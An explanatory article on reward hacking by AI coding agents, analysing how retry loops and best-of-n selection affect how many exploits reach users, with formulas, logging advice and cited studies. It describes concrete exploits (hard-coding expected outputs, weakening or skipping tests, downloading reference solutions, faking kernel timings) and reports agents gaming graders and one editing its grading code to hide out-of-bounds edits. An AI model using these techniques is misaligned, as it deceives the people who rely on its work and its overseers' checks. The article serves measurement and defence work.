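# Telling a model's tendency to exploit graders from the effects of its harness

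## What does it mean for gaming to come from the model or from the harness?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a file editor. Developers often accept or reject its work automatically, by running tests or asking another model for a score, and an agent can sometimes get its work accepted without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) attributes gaming to measurement, because a passing test is only a proxy for working code and some strategies pass the test without producing code that works. A gamed result may come from a model that games often, or from a harness, the software around the model, that ran the model many times and kept the one result that scored well.

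For example, a coding agent might get one try to fix a function that should convert dates written in a dozen styles into one standard form but fails on some of them. One test checks that the function converts "29 Feb 2024" to "2024-02-29". The agent leaves the function broken and adds a line that returns "2024-02-29" whenever the input is exactly "29 Feb 2024". The test passes, and the user receives the file.

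Suppose a different agent is given the same task, and its software starts fifty attempts in parallel. In forty-nine of them, the model works honestly on the function and fails the test. In the other, it adds the special-case line and passes. The software keeps that attempt and discards the rest, so the user receives a file identical to the first agent's.

Nothing in the file separates the two histories. A record of every try would: one gamed try out of one for the first agent, one out of fifty for the second. (One try is also very thin evidence. The first agent might game this task nine times in ten or one time in fifty, and only running it again would tell.)

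### Exploits, graders and harnesses

An exploit is an action that raises the grader's score without doing the task as intended. The grader is the tests, scoring code or judge used to decide whether to accept the work. The special-case line is an exploit. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists several others from software tasks: weakening a test's assertions, changing its expected output, marking it to be skipped, altering the environment in which the tests run, and looking up the published fix on GitHub.

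What counts as gaming is partly a matter of convention. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a judging model inspect 2,300 passing runs on a benchmark of terminal tasks, and it flagged 17 as gamed. Four of the 17 used answers fetched from outside the test environment, which the paper's rule counted as gaming but the narrower rule it built on did not list. A count of exploits should therefore be reported with the definition used.

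The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, starts attempts, returns feedback and chooses what to deliver. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tests and records the results. It adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. An exploit rate published for a coding product therefore measures the combination of the two. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, acknowledges that where each model runs in its own maker's harness, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the harness.

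### What counts as one attempt

Suppose an agent takes forty actions in a session, submits three times, and games the grader with a single action while preparing its second submission. Its exploit rate is 2.5% per action, 33% per submission and 100% per session. All three figures are correct, so readers can't interpret an exploit rate without knowing its unit.

The literature uses "attempt" and "turn" inconsistently. In their abstract, Bhandari and colleagues write of consistency across repeated attempts, meaning whole runs, and then of fewer attempts to solve the task, apparently meaning steps within a run. Their paper uses "turn" to mean one action and its result. In the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a turn lasts until the model stops working and would normally return control to the user, which may take many commands.

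The natural unit for separating model from harness is an attempt, which is one run of the model at the task between two of the harness's decisions, from a fresh start or a retry to a submission. The session above contains three attempts, and counting only the last submission would miss its exploit. Rogero relays a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

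Selection is the harness's choice of which attempt to keep, either by stopping at the first pass or by taking the highest score. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A model's propensity to game is the probability that a single attempt, before any selection, contains an exploit. This probability is defined for a stated task, prompt and history. A model that hard-codes the date in 2% of attempts from a clean start could do so much more often after ten failed tests, and both rates would be propensities of the same model.

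Training can greatly change a model's propensity to exploit graders. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that one model's rate of reward hacking on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 0.04 to 0.41 after further training that included a different task with an exploitable verifier.

Propensity also differs from the ability to find an exploit. One model may be able to rewrite a test file but never do it, while another looks for shortcuts in most attempts and rarely finds one that works.

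### Three ways to run a model more than once

The simplest harness of this sort is a loop that starts an attempt, runs the grader on the submission, and repeats until a submission passes or the loop reaches some cap. Developers call a crude version the "Ralph Wiggum" method, which Anthropic describes as hooks or scripts that keep an agent iterating. The attempts are independent if every round begins with a clean copy of the code and an empty conversation, though even one file left over from an earlier round can break that independence. When the attempts are independent, the thirtieth has the same chance of containing an exploit as the first.

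A harness can also run attempts in parallel and keep the best, which is called best-of-n. A test suite, a judging model or the user may choose the best attempt. Best-of-n is now a common product feature. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the command-line tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can request between one and four solutions to the same task. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives an example prompt in which an agent explores three fixes in separate copies of a codebase and a judge reviews them.

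In the remaining pattern, the harness gives the model feedback on the failed attempt, such as test output, an error message or a reviewer's reason. The goal command in Claude Code works this way. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass", and the model starts work. Each time it finishes a turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model, which returns a verdict (met, not yet met or impossible) and a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the main model begins another turn with that reason as guidance. The user can limit the loop by adding a clause to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns".

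The grader in this loop is a model that runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the conversation already shows, according to Anthropic's documentation for the command. Anthropic advises users there to state whatever must not change along the way, such as that no other test file is modified. That constraint rules out one family of exploits if the transcript gives the checker enough to enforce it. It does not rule out the special-case line in the date function, because adding that line modifies no test file.

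Real systems mix these patterns. One well-documented early example is *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a system built to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades each fix with tests hidden from the system. CodeMonkeys made ten separate attempts at each bug. In each attempt, a model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first wrote a script meant to reproduce the bug, then wrote a fix, ran the script before and after applying it, and revised both based on the output. The script stage and the fix stage could each take up to eight iterations. The harness then ran all ten scripts against all ten fixes, kept the three fixes that passed the most scripts, and started a final loop in which the model could write more tests to distinguish between the three before choosing one.

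Ehrlich and colleagues compared different ways of choosing from the same pool of candidate fixes. Choosing at random would have solved 45.8% of the bugs. Their selector solved 57.4%, and one that always picked a correct fix when the pool contained one would have solved 69.8%. In its shorter account of the project, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab notes that better selection could raise scores considerably without changing the candidate generators.

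These are rates of correct fixes, not of gaming, but they show how much an agent's result can depend on the harness. With the model's behaviour held fixed, the rate is 24 percentage points higher when the harness chooses perfectly than when it chooses at random.

CodeMonkeys also had two graders. Model-written scripts chose the fix, and hidden tests scored it. A fix that games the scripts gets chosen but may still fail the hidden tests, so it matters which grader an exploit is supposed to have gamed.

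### Picking exploits out, or bringing them about

A harness can raise the amount of gaming that reaches the user without changing anything the model does, by sampling more attempts and selecting with a grader that scores the gaming ones higher. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses the term "inference-time reward hacking" for a decline in quality caused by the selection budget alone, with no weight updates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that best-of-n only returns outputs the model produced by itself, so selection cannot create an exploit. The chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability per attempt and the number of attempts. If that probability is 2%, fifty independent attempts contain at least one exploit about 64% of the time.

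Drawing more samples doesn't make the grader better at catching wrong solutions, either. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that when tests sometimes pass wrong solutions, resampling until one passes cannot lower the probability that the passing solution is wrong. This limits accuracy however large the sampling budget. These false positives include honest mistakes that weak tests miss, so a high false-positive rate alone is not evidence of exploits.

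The harness can also affect gaming through what it shows the model. Suppose the date test fails and the harness returns the full message: expected "2024-02-29", got nothing. The model now has the exact string it would need to hard-code. Its next attempt may be more likely than the first to contain an exploit, and in that case the harness has changed the behaviour itself. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied such a loop, in which a model revised text in response to an evaluator's comments and scores, without any training. It defined reward hacking as a significant divergence between the evaluator's scores and those of human annotators. The history of earlier attempts can matter as much as any single message. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often needed several rounds to discover a hack and then almost always repeated it.

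The two routes can occur in the same harness. Bhandari and colleagues studied a harness in which, at every action, one model proposes four or eight next steps, another picks one, and only that step runs. They note that choosing among finished runs cannot change what happens inside any of them. Choosing among actions can, because each chosen action becomes part of what the model sees next. In one task, the selecting model picked a step that tried to reach the benchmark's own GitHub repository, reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. It then picked steps that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. It would be wrong to blame either component alone, because the proposing model had to offer those steps and a different selector might not have picked them.

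That was one case in 1,870 passing runs with the selector. Overall, the judge flagged 0.7% of passing runs with the selector and 0.9% without it, a difference well within what chance could produce. More selection creates an opportunity for gaming, but how much gaming follows depends on what the selector rewards and which solutions the model generates.

### Why the source matters

The remedy depends on whether the gaming comes from the model or the harness. If selection is picking rare exploits out of mostly honest work, it makes more sense to start with the grader than the model. A second hidden test with another date would have rejected the special-case line, and the forty-nine honest failures would still have failed. Rogero finds that the sources he surveys generally agree that tests which are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking. Letting the selector sometimes pass over the top-scoring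 candidate looks easier, but the evidence that it helps is limited. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on robot-control models with 75 candidates per choice and found only a modest benefit.

If feedback causes the gaming, the fix is to change what the model sees between attempts. For example, a harness could report that one date test failed without showing the expected string. Withholding that detail would also make it harder for the model to repair the code honestly.

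A model with a high propensity to game graders from a clean start needs more training or replacement with a different model. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. A perfect filter on such a model's output would keep the exploits from the user, but only by discarding about four in five attempts.

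## How much gaming can a harness deliver from a model that rarely cheats?

A model that games 2% of its attempts is at the opposite extreme from one that games 80%. How many of its exploits reach the user depends on how many attempts the harness makes, how it picks a winner and, less obviously, how often the model can do the task honestly. When the attempts are independent, the answer follows from a short probability calculation.

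### Retrying until something passes

Each attempt is an honest pass with probability h, a passing exploit with probability e, and a failure otherwise. An honest pass is any accepted attempt that contains no exploit, even if it has a bug that the tests miss. An exploit that the grader rejects counts here as a failure. The harness starts afresh after each failure and stops at the first pass or after n attempts.

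To deliver an exploit on attempt k, the harness must see k − 1 failures in a row and then a passing exploit. The probability of that is (1 − e − h)ᵏ⁻¹ × e. Adding these terms from k = 1 to k = n gives a geometric series, which sums to:

delivered exploit rate = e/(e + h) × [1 − (1 − e − h)ⁿ]

The bracket is the probability that the harness accepts a result within n attempts. The fraction in front of it is the gamed share of accepted results, and it doesn't contain n.

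If a model has h = 0.30 and e = 0.02, a harness that allows one attempt delivers an exploit on 2% of tasks. With ten attempts, the rate rises to 6.1%, and no number of attempts can push it past 6.25%. Honest results rise in proportion, from 30% of tasks to 91.8%. The gamed share of accepted results is therefore 6.25% however many attempts are allowed, and any single accepted result is as trustworthy as it was with one attempt. Ten attempts triple the number of exploits that reach the user only because more tasks end in an accepted result.

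The same formula covers a harness that runs all n attempts in parallel and picks at random among those that pass, because the order of the attempts makes no difference. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this selector for correct and incorrect answers, so h corresponds to the chance that an answer is correct and accepted, and e to the chance that it is wrong and accepted. The paper also shows that accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most n times the average false-positive rate, compared with a grader that never accepts them. If a grader passes 1% of wrong answers, the loss with five attempts is at most five percentage points. Weak tests can therefore look harmless in a pilot with few attempts.

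### Tasks the model cannot do honestly

The model cannot pass some tasks honestly, perhaps because a test contains a mistake or because the problem is too hard for it. Then h = 0, the fraction in the formula becomes 1, and the delivered exploit rate is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For the same model with e = 0.02, this is 18.3% at ten attempts, three times the rate on the feasible task. Honest passes ended most loops early on that task, but here each loop continues until the model exploits the grader or reaches the cap.

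Real workloads mix feasible and impossible tasks. The averages below are for a batch with half of each, where h = 0.30 for feasible tasks, h = 0 for impossible ones, and e = 0.02 for both.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks ending in an honest pass | Tasks ending in an exploit | Gamed share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| 50 | 46.9% | 34.9% | 42.7% |

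The gamed share was constant for a single kind of task, but in the mixed batch it nearly doubles between one attempt and ten because the mix of open tasks changes, even though the model stays the same. By the tenth attempt, the harness has closed almost all of the feasible tasks, and 96% of those still open are impossible. Of the results it accepts on that attempt, 65% are exploits. Retries shift acceptances towards tasks the model cannot do honestly, so someone who audits only accepted work could easily think the model had started to cheat more.

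Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern with wrong solutions that pass unit tests. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, even though each sample was drawn independently. They traced the rise to differences in problem difficulty: models solved the easy problems within a few tries, and false positives were more likely on the hard ones that remained. Their appendix represents this in a simple mathematical model with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Wrong solutions then make up 16% of what the tests accept on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

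Most of these wrong solutions are probably honest mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified and manually reviewed 100 agent patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. It classed 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes. So the easy-and-hard mechanism is well supported, but the size of its effect on actual exploits depends on values of e that neither paper measured.

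Whether the extra attempts are worth making depends on how much harm a gamed result does. If each exploit does four times as much harm as an honest result does good, the value of the mixed batch peaks at three attempts and is negative by the tenth. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar result with real samples. At the same ratio of harm to benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation was treated as free.

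### When the highest score wins

A harness that ranks attempts by score can deliver much more gaming than one that stops at the first passing attempt. For example, graders of kernels (programs for graphics chips) measure how fast they run, and an exploit can fake almost any speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, reports agents that hid execution time from the timers and others that cached results from an earlier iteration of the timing loop. Its harness defends against caching partly by moving the data to a new memory address on every iteration, so that a kernel can't use the address to look up a stored answer. According to *CompoundingKernel* (2026), the benchmark rejected 14.5% of its own agents' submissions as reward hacks. The same paper cites a stricter re-evaluation of another kernel benchmark, KernelBench, which cut the best model's result from 1.43× to 0.88×.

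Suppose every passing exploit outscores every honest attempt. The harness then delivers an exploit whenever at least one of the n attempts is a passing exploit, so the delivered exploit rate is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, however good the model is at the task. With e = 0.02 and fifty attempts, that rate is 63.6%. A model with h = 0.30 will almost certainly have produced several honest solutions in fifty attempts, but on nearly two tasks in three the harness discards them all and delivers an exploit.

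If the ranking is reversed, the selector detects exploits and picks one only when no honest attempt passed. The probability that an exploit gets through is then (1 − h)ⁿ − (1 − h − e)ⁿ, the chance that none of the n attempts passes honestly and at least one passes by an exploit. On the feasible task this rises slightly, to 2.9% at three attempts, and then falls towards zero. The three harnesses below run the same model on the same task (h = 0.30, e = 0.02).

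| What the harness keeps | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first pass | 2.0% | 6.1% | 6.25% |
| The top score, where exploits score highest | 2.0% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| An honest pass if there is one | 2.0% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |

Ten attempts can thus multiply the exploit rate by nine or cut it by almost two-thirds, depending only on the rule for choosing among them. On an impossible task, the reversed ranking doesn't help because there is no honest pass to rank first, so the selector must be allowed to deliver nothing.

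Real selectors recognise exploits imperfectly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one used in training. After a submission passes the tests, a judging model checks the code and the verifier for signs of reward hacking, and a submission it classes as a successful hack earns zero reward. Suppose a harness ran a similar judge before delivery, and the judge caught 90% of passing exploits and never rejected honest work. The effective e would drop from 0.02 to 0.002. With ten tries at the feasible task, the retry loop would then deliver an exploit 0.64% of the time, less than a third of the model's own rate per attempt.

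But each rejection also triggers another attempt, which gives the judge another chance to miss an exploit. On the impossible task, the delivered rate with this judge is 2.0% at ten attempts and 9.5% at fifty. The harness also can't make up for a weak judge by calling it repeatedly on the same candidate. A judge that overlooks an exploit once will often overlook it again because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out, repeated calls on one candidate are not independent.

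### A ceiling on what selection can do

No selector, however badly designed, could have delivered more than 18.3% in the ten-attempt column. Selection can only pass on an exploit that some attempt produced. If a single attempt contains one with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of n attempts contains one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so for any rule of selection:

delivered exploit rate ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

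Stopping early doesn't get round this, because whatever the harness delivers is still one of the n attempts it might have made.

A model may have a high p on some tasks and a p of zero on others, but the bound still holds if p is the average over tasks. The function 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is concave because its second derivative, −n(n − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻², is never positive. By Jensen's inequality, its average over many tasks is therefore at most its value at the average p. Once the model has exploited a task, further exploits on that task don't add to the count of exploited tasks, so spreading the same number of exploits unevenly cannot raise that count. For example, suppose a 2% average comes entirely from 4% of tasks, on which the model games half its attempts. Ten attempts per task then expose an exploit on 4.0% of tasks, compared with the 18.3% ceiling.

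*Whether or Where?* gives a similar bound for two graders that rank the same pool of answers and agree on everything except the top fraction δ of scores. The expected quality of the best-of-n answer can differ between the two graders by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible quality. A flaw confined to the top 1% of scores therefore has little effect until the harness draws on the order of a hundred samples.

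The ceiling also implies that, for selection alone to explain a delivered rate D, the rate of gaming per attempt, p, must be at least 1 − (1 − D)¹ᐟⁿ. If a product delivers exploits on 5% of tasks and makes fifty independent attempts at each, a model that cheats on about 0.1% of attempts could produce that rate, given a selector that always picks the exploit.

A delivered rate above the ceiling is more useful for attribution. Suppose a model games 2% of single attempts and the harness makes four attempts per task. Selection can then account for exploits in the delivered results for at most 7.8% of tasks. If an audit finds them for 15%, something besides selection is raising the rate. Perhaps the harness passes test output from failed attempts to later ones, or adds an instruction that the single-attempt runs lacked.

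The comparison is valid only if p and the rate in the delivered work cover the same exploits and the same tasks, with the same weights. If an auditor counts hard-coded answers in the delivered work but only edited tests in the single attempts, the ceiling is for a different exploit. The estimate of p is also uncertain. Two exploits in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of around 7% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, the four-attempt ceiling would be about 25%, and the 15% would not be surprising.

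A delivered rate below the ceiling is much less informative, because feedback could still be raising the rate of gaming without pushing the total above the ceiling. When p is large, the ceiling itself is uninformative. At 14.5% per attempt, the share of submissions that SOL-ExecBench rejected, the ceiling for ten attempts is 79%. The bound also assumes that n counts every choice the harness had, so it does not apply to designs like that of Bhandari and colleagues, where a selector picks each action within a run.

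### The winner's curse

Selection by score has a second effect, which occurs even without exploits. In an auction where nobody knows what the item is worth, the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated its value most, and so overpays. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this idea from research on auctions by Capen and colleagues (1971) and Thaler (1988) to the "optimizer's curse" that Smith and Winkler (2006) described in managerial decisions.

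A noisy grader can also inflate a harness's top score, even if none of the programs exploits it. If ten programs are equally good and the grader's scores scatter around their true quality with a standard deviation of five points, the top score will be about 7.7 points too high on average. A drop in a best-of-n score on re-testing is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and the drop expected from chance alone depends on n.

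Even people who should know about the winner's curse make errors because of it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and Bastani, 2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that proposed data-driven decision rules. All but two judged the rule with a model estimated from data, and the curse biases the results of this method upwards. Splitting the sample, a common defence, did not remove the bias.

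Exploits and the curse can also combine. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search over versions of a harness for code-security tasks. One version scored 100 on the 30 tasks that guided the search, compared with 46.7 for the original harness. The paper calls that score an artefact and finds that none of the apparent security carried over to other tasks. It therefore gives no weight to its own preferred harness's security score of 93.3 on the search tasks, and relies instead on tasks that the search never saw, where the combined scores were 86.7 and 66.7.

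### Best-of-n against learned reward models

Most of the theory about selection and gaming concerns a different grader, the learned reward model, which is a neural network trained, usually on people's preferences, to score responses. Researchers use best-of-n to pick the response with the highest score out of n, then check its true quality with a better measure. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large.

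Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of the decline in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They treat best-of-n as subject to the winner's curse. Their main theorem shows that, as n grows, the expected true quality of the chosen response either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. When quality rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. The theorem's label, "inevitability of reward hacking", overstates the result, because the theorem also allows quality to improve steadily.

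When a model cheats in only 2% of attempts, keeping the highest-scoring of n attempts can first raise and then lower the quality of the result. Suppose that the top 2% of the model's attempts by score are worthless exploits, and that below them true quality rises evenly with rank, from 0 to nearly 1. The expected quality of the attempt kept is then n/(n + 1) × 0.98ⁿ⁺¹. This is 0.48 for a single attempt and rises to 0.74 at seven, as selection finds better honest work, then falls as exploits are selected more often. By 34 attempts it is below 0.48, and the harness would do better to keep a single attempt without looking at its score.

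Khalaf and colleagues built a controlled version of this. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and scored them with a reward model trained on preferences. They set the true score equal to the reward model's score, except among the top-scoring responses, where the true score fell as the reward model's score rose. Under best-of-n selection, the true score of the chosen response rose and then collapsed as n grew. Even when the two scores differed for only the top 5% of responses, a softened selector, which sometimes passes over the top candidate, did about 10% better than plain best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

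A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Scores from AlpacaRM, an established reward model, served as the measure of true quality. Much smaller reward models were trained on AlpacaRM's preferences, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with either none or a quarter of the labels corrupted. In some runs quality again peaked and then fell. In others the small model disagreed with AlpacaRM from the start, and the best policy was not to select at all. Because AlpacaRM is itself a reward model, the experiment shows selection amplifying one network's disagreement with another, but does not directly show that people would find the chosen responses worse.

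In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chose among them mainly with a reward model called OASST, and checked the choices against correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On the harder and more varied BigBench-Hard, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% with 512 responses, because the reward model led the harness to reject nearly every correct answer.

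Their remedy is a real example of a selector that lowers the rate of gaming. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Where the prediction fails, the response is unusual, and the selector subtracts a penalty from its score. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, confident and wrong solution to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. With the penalty, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0% using the combined score, but stayed at about 22% using the penalty alone.

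This penalty relies on bad responses being rare. If a model hard-coded the expected answer in most of its attempts, a detector of unusual responses trained on its output would probably not flag hard-coding, because it would be typical. The method therefore suits a harness that selects occasional exploits from mostly honest work, but it would be a poor defence against a model that often exploits graders.

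The experiments in *Whether or Where?* suggest that the decline occurs only in some settings. With four reward models and 256 answers per problem from a different language model, the paper found no statistically supported decline on GSM8K or a harder mathematics set in the usual format. It also examined 13 reward models on five public tasks. The answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 pairings, all in code generation. In one of these, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others, any selection at all made results worse. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, conclude from theory that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for the rate at which its responses win pairwise comparisons, though it remains open to hacking when n is large.

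### Where the analogy with tests fails

Khalaf and colleagues assume that the reward model gives every response its own score. A test suite that returns only pass or fail gives thousands of attempts the same score. Once an attempt passes, there is no higher score to look for, so the search never reaches the extreme scores where exploits crowd out honest work. This is why the retry formula levels off at 6.25% while the highest-score formula climbs towards 100%. For the same reason, more retries never reduce the number of honest results delivered, whereas Yu and colleagues saw correct answers disappear as n grew. Pass/fail retries do make the results the harness accepts less reliable, but only when tasks differ.

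The form of the grader's score matters here, even when the answers themselves are simply right or wrong. They were in Yu and colleagues' experiments, and selection still went wrong because it ranked them by a continuous score. The reward-model results are therefore a fair guide to software tasks graded on speed or on a judging model's mark out of 100, but a poor guide to a loop that runs a test suite until every test passes.

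"Hacking" also has different meanings across papers, and in the reward-model papers it means that true quality falls while the score rises. The laundry solution was simply a mistake in a style that the reward model scored highly, not an attempt to get round the grader. This kind of decline in quality reflects the grader's errors and the selection pressure, and it gives no estimate of e.

Finally, an agent with write access can sometimes alter its grader, whereas a response to a mathematics problem can't alter the network that scores it. *Harmony Harness* notes that any harness able to write to the files that score it could raise its score by editing them, and that the code of one system it compares against has no hard constraint preventing this. If one attempt edits a shared test file, the next attempt inherits the edit, so the attempts are no longer independent and the ceiling does not apply.

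## Which attempts must be logged, and what should an exploit rate be divided by?

The formulas for retries and best-of-n use three rates for single attempts: how often an attempt contains an exploit (p), how often it passes by using one (e), and how often it passes honestly (h). Users of an agent product usually have only the delivered results, which aren't enough to recover these rates.

Suppose two models run in a harness that retries until an attempt passes, up to fifty times. The first has e = 0.02 and h = 0.30. The second has e = 0.06 and h = 0.90, so on each attempt it is three times as likely to pass by exploiting the grader and three times as likely to pass by doing the task properly. Both deliver exploits on 6.25% of tasks and honest work on the rest. A third model could match the first except that it tries an exploit the grader rejects in a further 30% of its attempts, and its delivered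 results would look the same as the first model's.

Logging only the number of attempts recovers some of the missing information. Over 1,000 tasks, the first model needs about 3,125 attempts and the second about 1,040. This harness delivers every attempt that passes, so dividing the delivered exploits (about 62 for each model) by the number of attempts gives 2% and 6%. But the third model's failed exploits can't be identified from the number of attempts. The division also doesn't work for a harness that keeps the highest-scoring attempt, because that harness discards passing attempts too.

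The discarded attempts may also differ from the delivered ones, because the harness discarded them based on their scores, and exploits affect scores. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Delivered results overstate a model's propensity to exploit if exploits usually outscore honest work, and understate it if the grader catches most of them.

### What to log for each attempt

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on a task: the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. When a harness makes many attempts, the log also needs to record their order and why the harness kept one over another, because no single transcript shows this.

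| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Task, and the attempt's place in the order | Separates first attempts from retries, and easy tasks from hard ones |
| Parent attempt, if there is one | Shows whether the attempt inherited files or notes |
| The model's full input | Allows comparison of attempts with and without feedback |
| All actions and their outputs | Reveals exploits that failed or that the model undid |
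| Every score from every grader | Separates passing exploits from failed ones |
| Exploit label, with the definition and the labeller | Allows a recount under another definition |
| The selector's decision and its reason | Shows whether selection favoured exploits |
| Crashes, timeouts and refusals | Fixes the denominator |

The log must include the model's full actions because a model can hide what it did. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, reports that a model called Inkling edited the code that collects its changes for grading. It did this to hide edits outside the permitted folders, and then reverted what it had done. An audit of the submitted files alone could easily have missed this.

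The entry for the parent attempt matters when a new attempt inherits only part of an earlier one. Cole and colleagues took 192 finished pieces of work and started new runs that inherited the submitted files but nothing else from the earlier run. Such a run could be classified as a first attempt based on its conversation or as a retry based on its files.

The log should also include version numbers. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded the container image, harness version, agent version and full action trace for every run of *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Without these records, nobody could tell whether a rise in gaming after a software update came from a new model or a new harness.

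Leaving out crashes and timeouts changes the exploit rate. Desai and colleagues sorted 746 failed runs by cause and set aside 141 in which the infrastructure had crashed before the agent did anything, along with 79 that had too little evidence to classify. They classed 81 of the remaining 526 runs (15.4%) as reward hacking. The rate falls to 13.4% if the denominator includes the 79 unclear runs, and to 10.9% if it includes all 746. Excluding the crashes is reasonable because the model never acted, but excluding the unclear runs means assuming that they contain exploits at the same rate as the clear ones.

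Re-running failed attempts can bias the rate too. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set their retry policy before evaluating models on *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair broken online services. They re-ran attempts that failed because of the infrastructure or the harness, and kept timeouts as results of the model. They also retried up to three times when a model refused a task as a cybersecurity risk, which is harder to justify when measuring exploits, because refusals may not be random. When METR tested prompts on OpenAI's o3, it re-ran requests that OpenAI's usage filter had blocked. METR noted that the filter may have blocked runs with reward hacking more often than other runs, which would make METR's counts too low.

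### The same log gives three exploit rates

Suppose a complete log holds 1,000 attempts. Forty contain an exploit, and 20 of those pass the grader. Another 300 attempts pass honestly.

- 40 of 1,000 attempts contain an exploit: 4%.
- 20 of 1,000 attempts pass by means of an exploit: 2%.
- 20 of the 320 attempts that pass are exploits: 6.25%.

The 4% is the model's propensity, p. The 2% is e, the rate used in the retry formula, and it depends on the grader as well as the model. The 6.25% is the chance that an accepted result is gamed, which is what a user wants to know. It is a poor measure of the model's tendency to cheat because it also depends on how good the model is at the task. If the model passed honestly 600 times instead of 300, with the same 40 exploits, the figure would fall to 3.2%.

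Dividing by tasks gives yet another rate, the share of tasks on which the model exploited the grader at least once. If the log covers ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the 40 exploits could fall on as few as four tasks or as many as 40, so this rate could be anywhere from 4% to 40%.

Published rates don't always make clear what they were divided by. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, with test files that the agents could read and edit, and held back some of the test cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that, on coding tasks prone to reward hacking, the older Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests 5% of the time and triggered a classifier 14% of the time. Gabor and colleagues tried to compare their results with these rates but found it unclear what Anthropic had divided by.

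In EvilGenie's data, 4.2% of all Sonnet 4 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. These cases made up 8.7% of the submissions that passed the visible tests. Anthropic's 5% is therefore slightly higher than EvilGenie's figure if the denominator is all submissions, and much lower if it is only those that passed the visible tests. A third of these cases were honest solutions that the held-out tests rejected. The 14% is even harder to compare, because a judging model flagged 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs in EvilGenie under a strict definition, and 25.3% when it also counted heuristic solutions, which handle many of the test cases without solving the problem in general.

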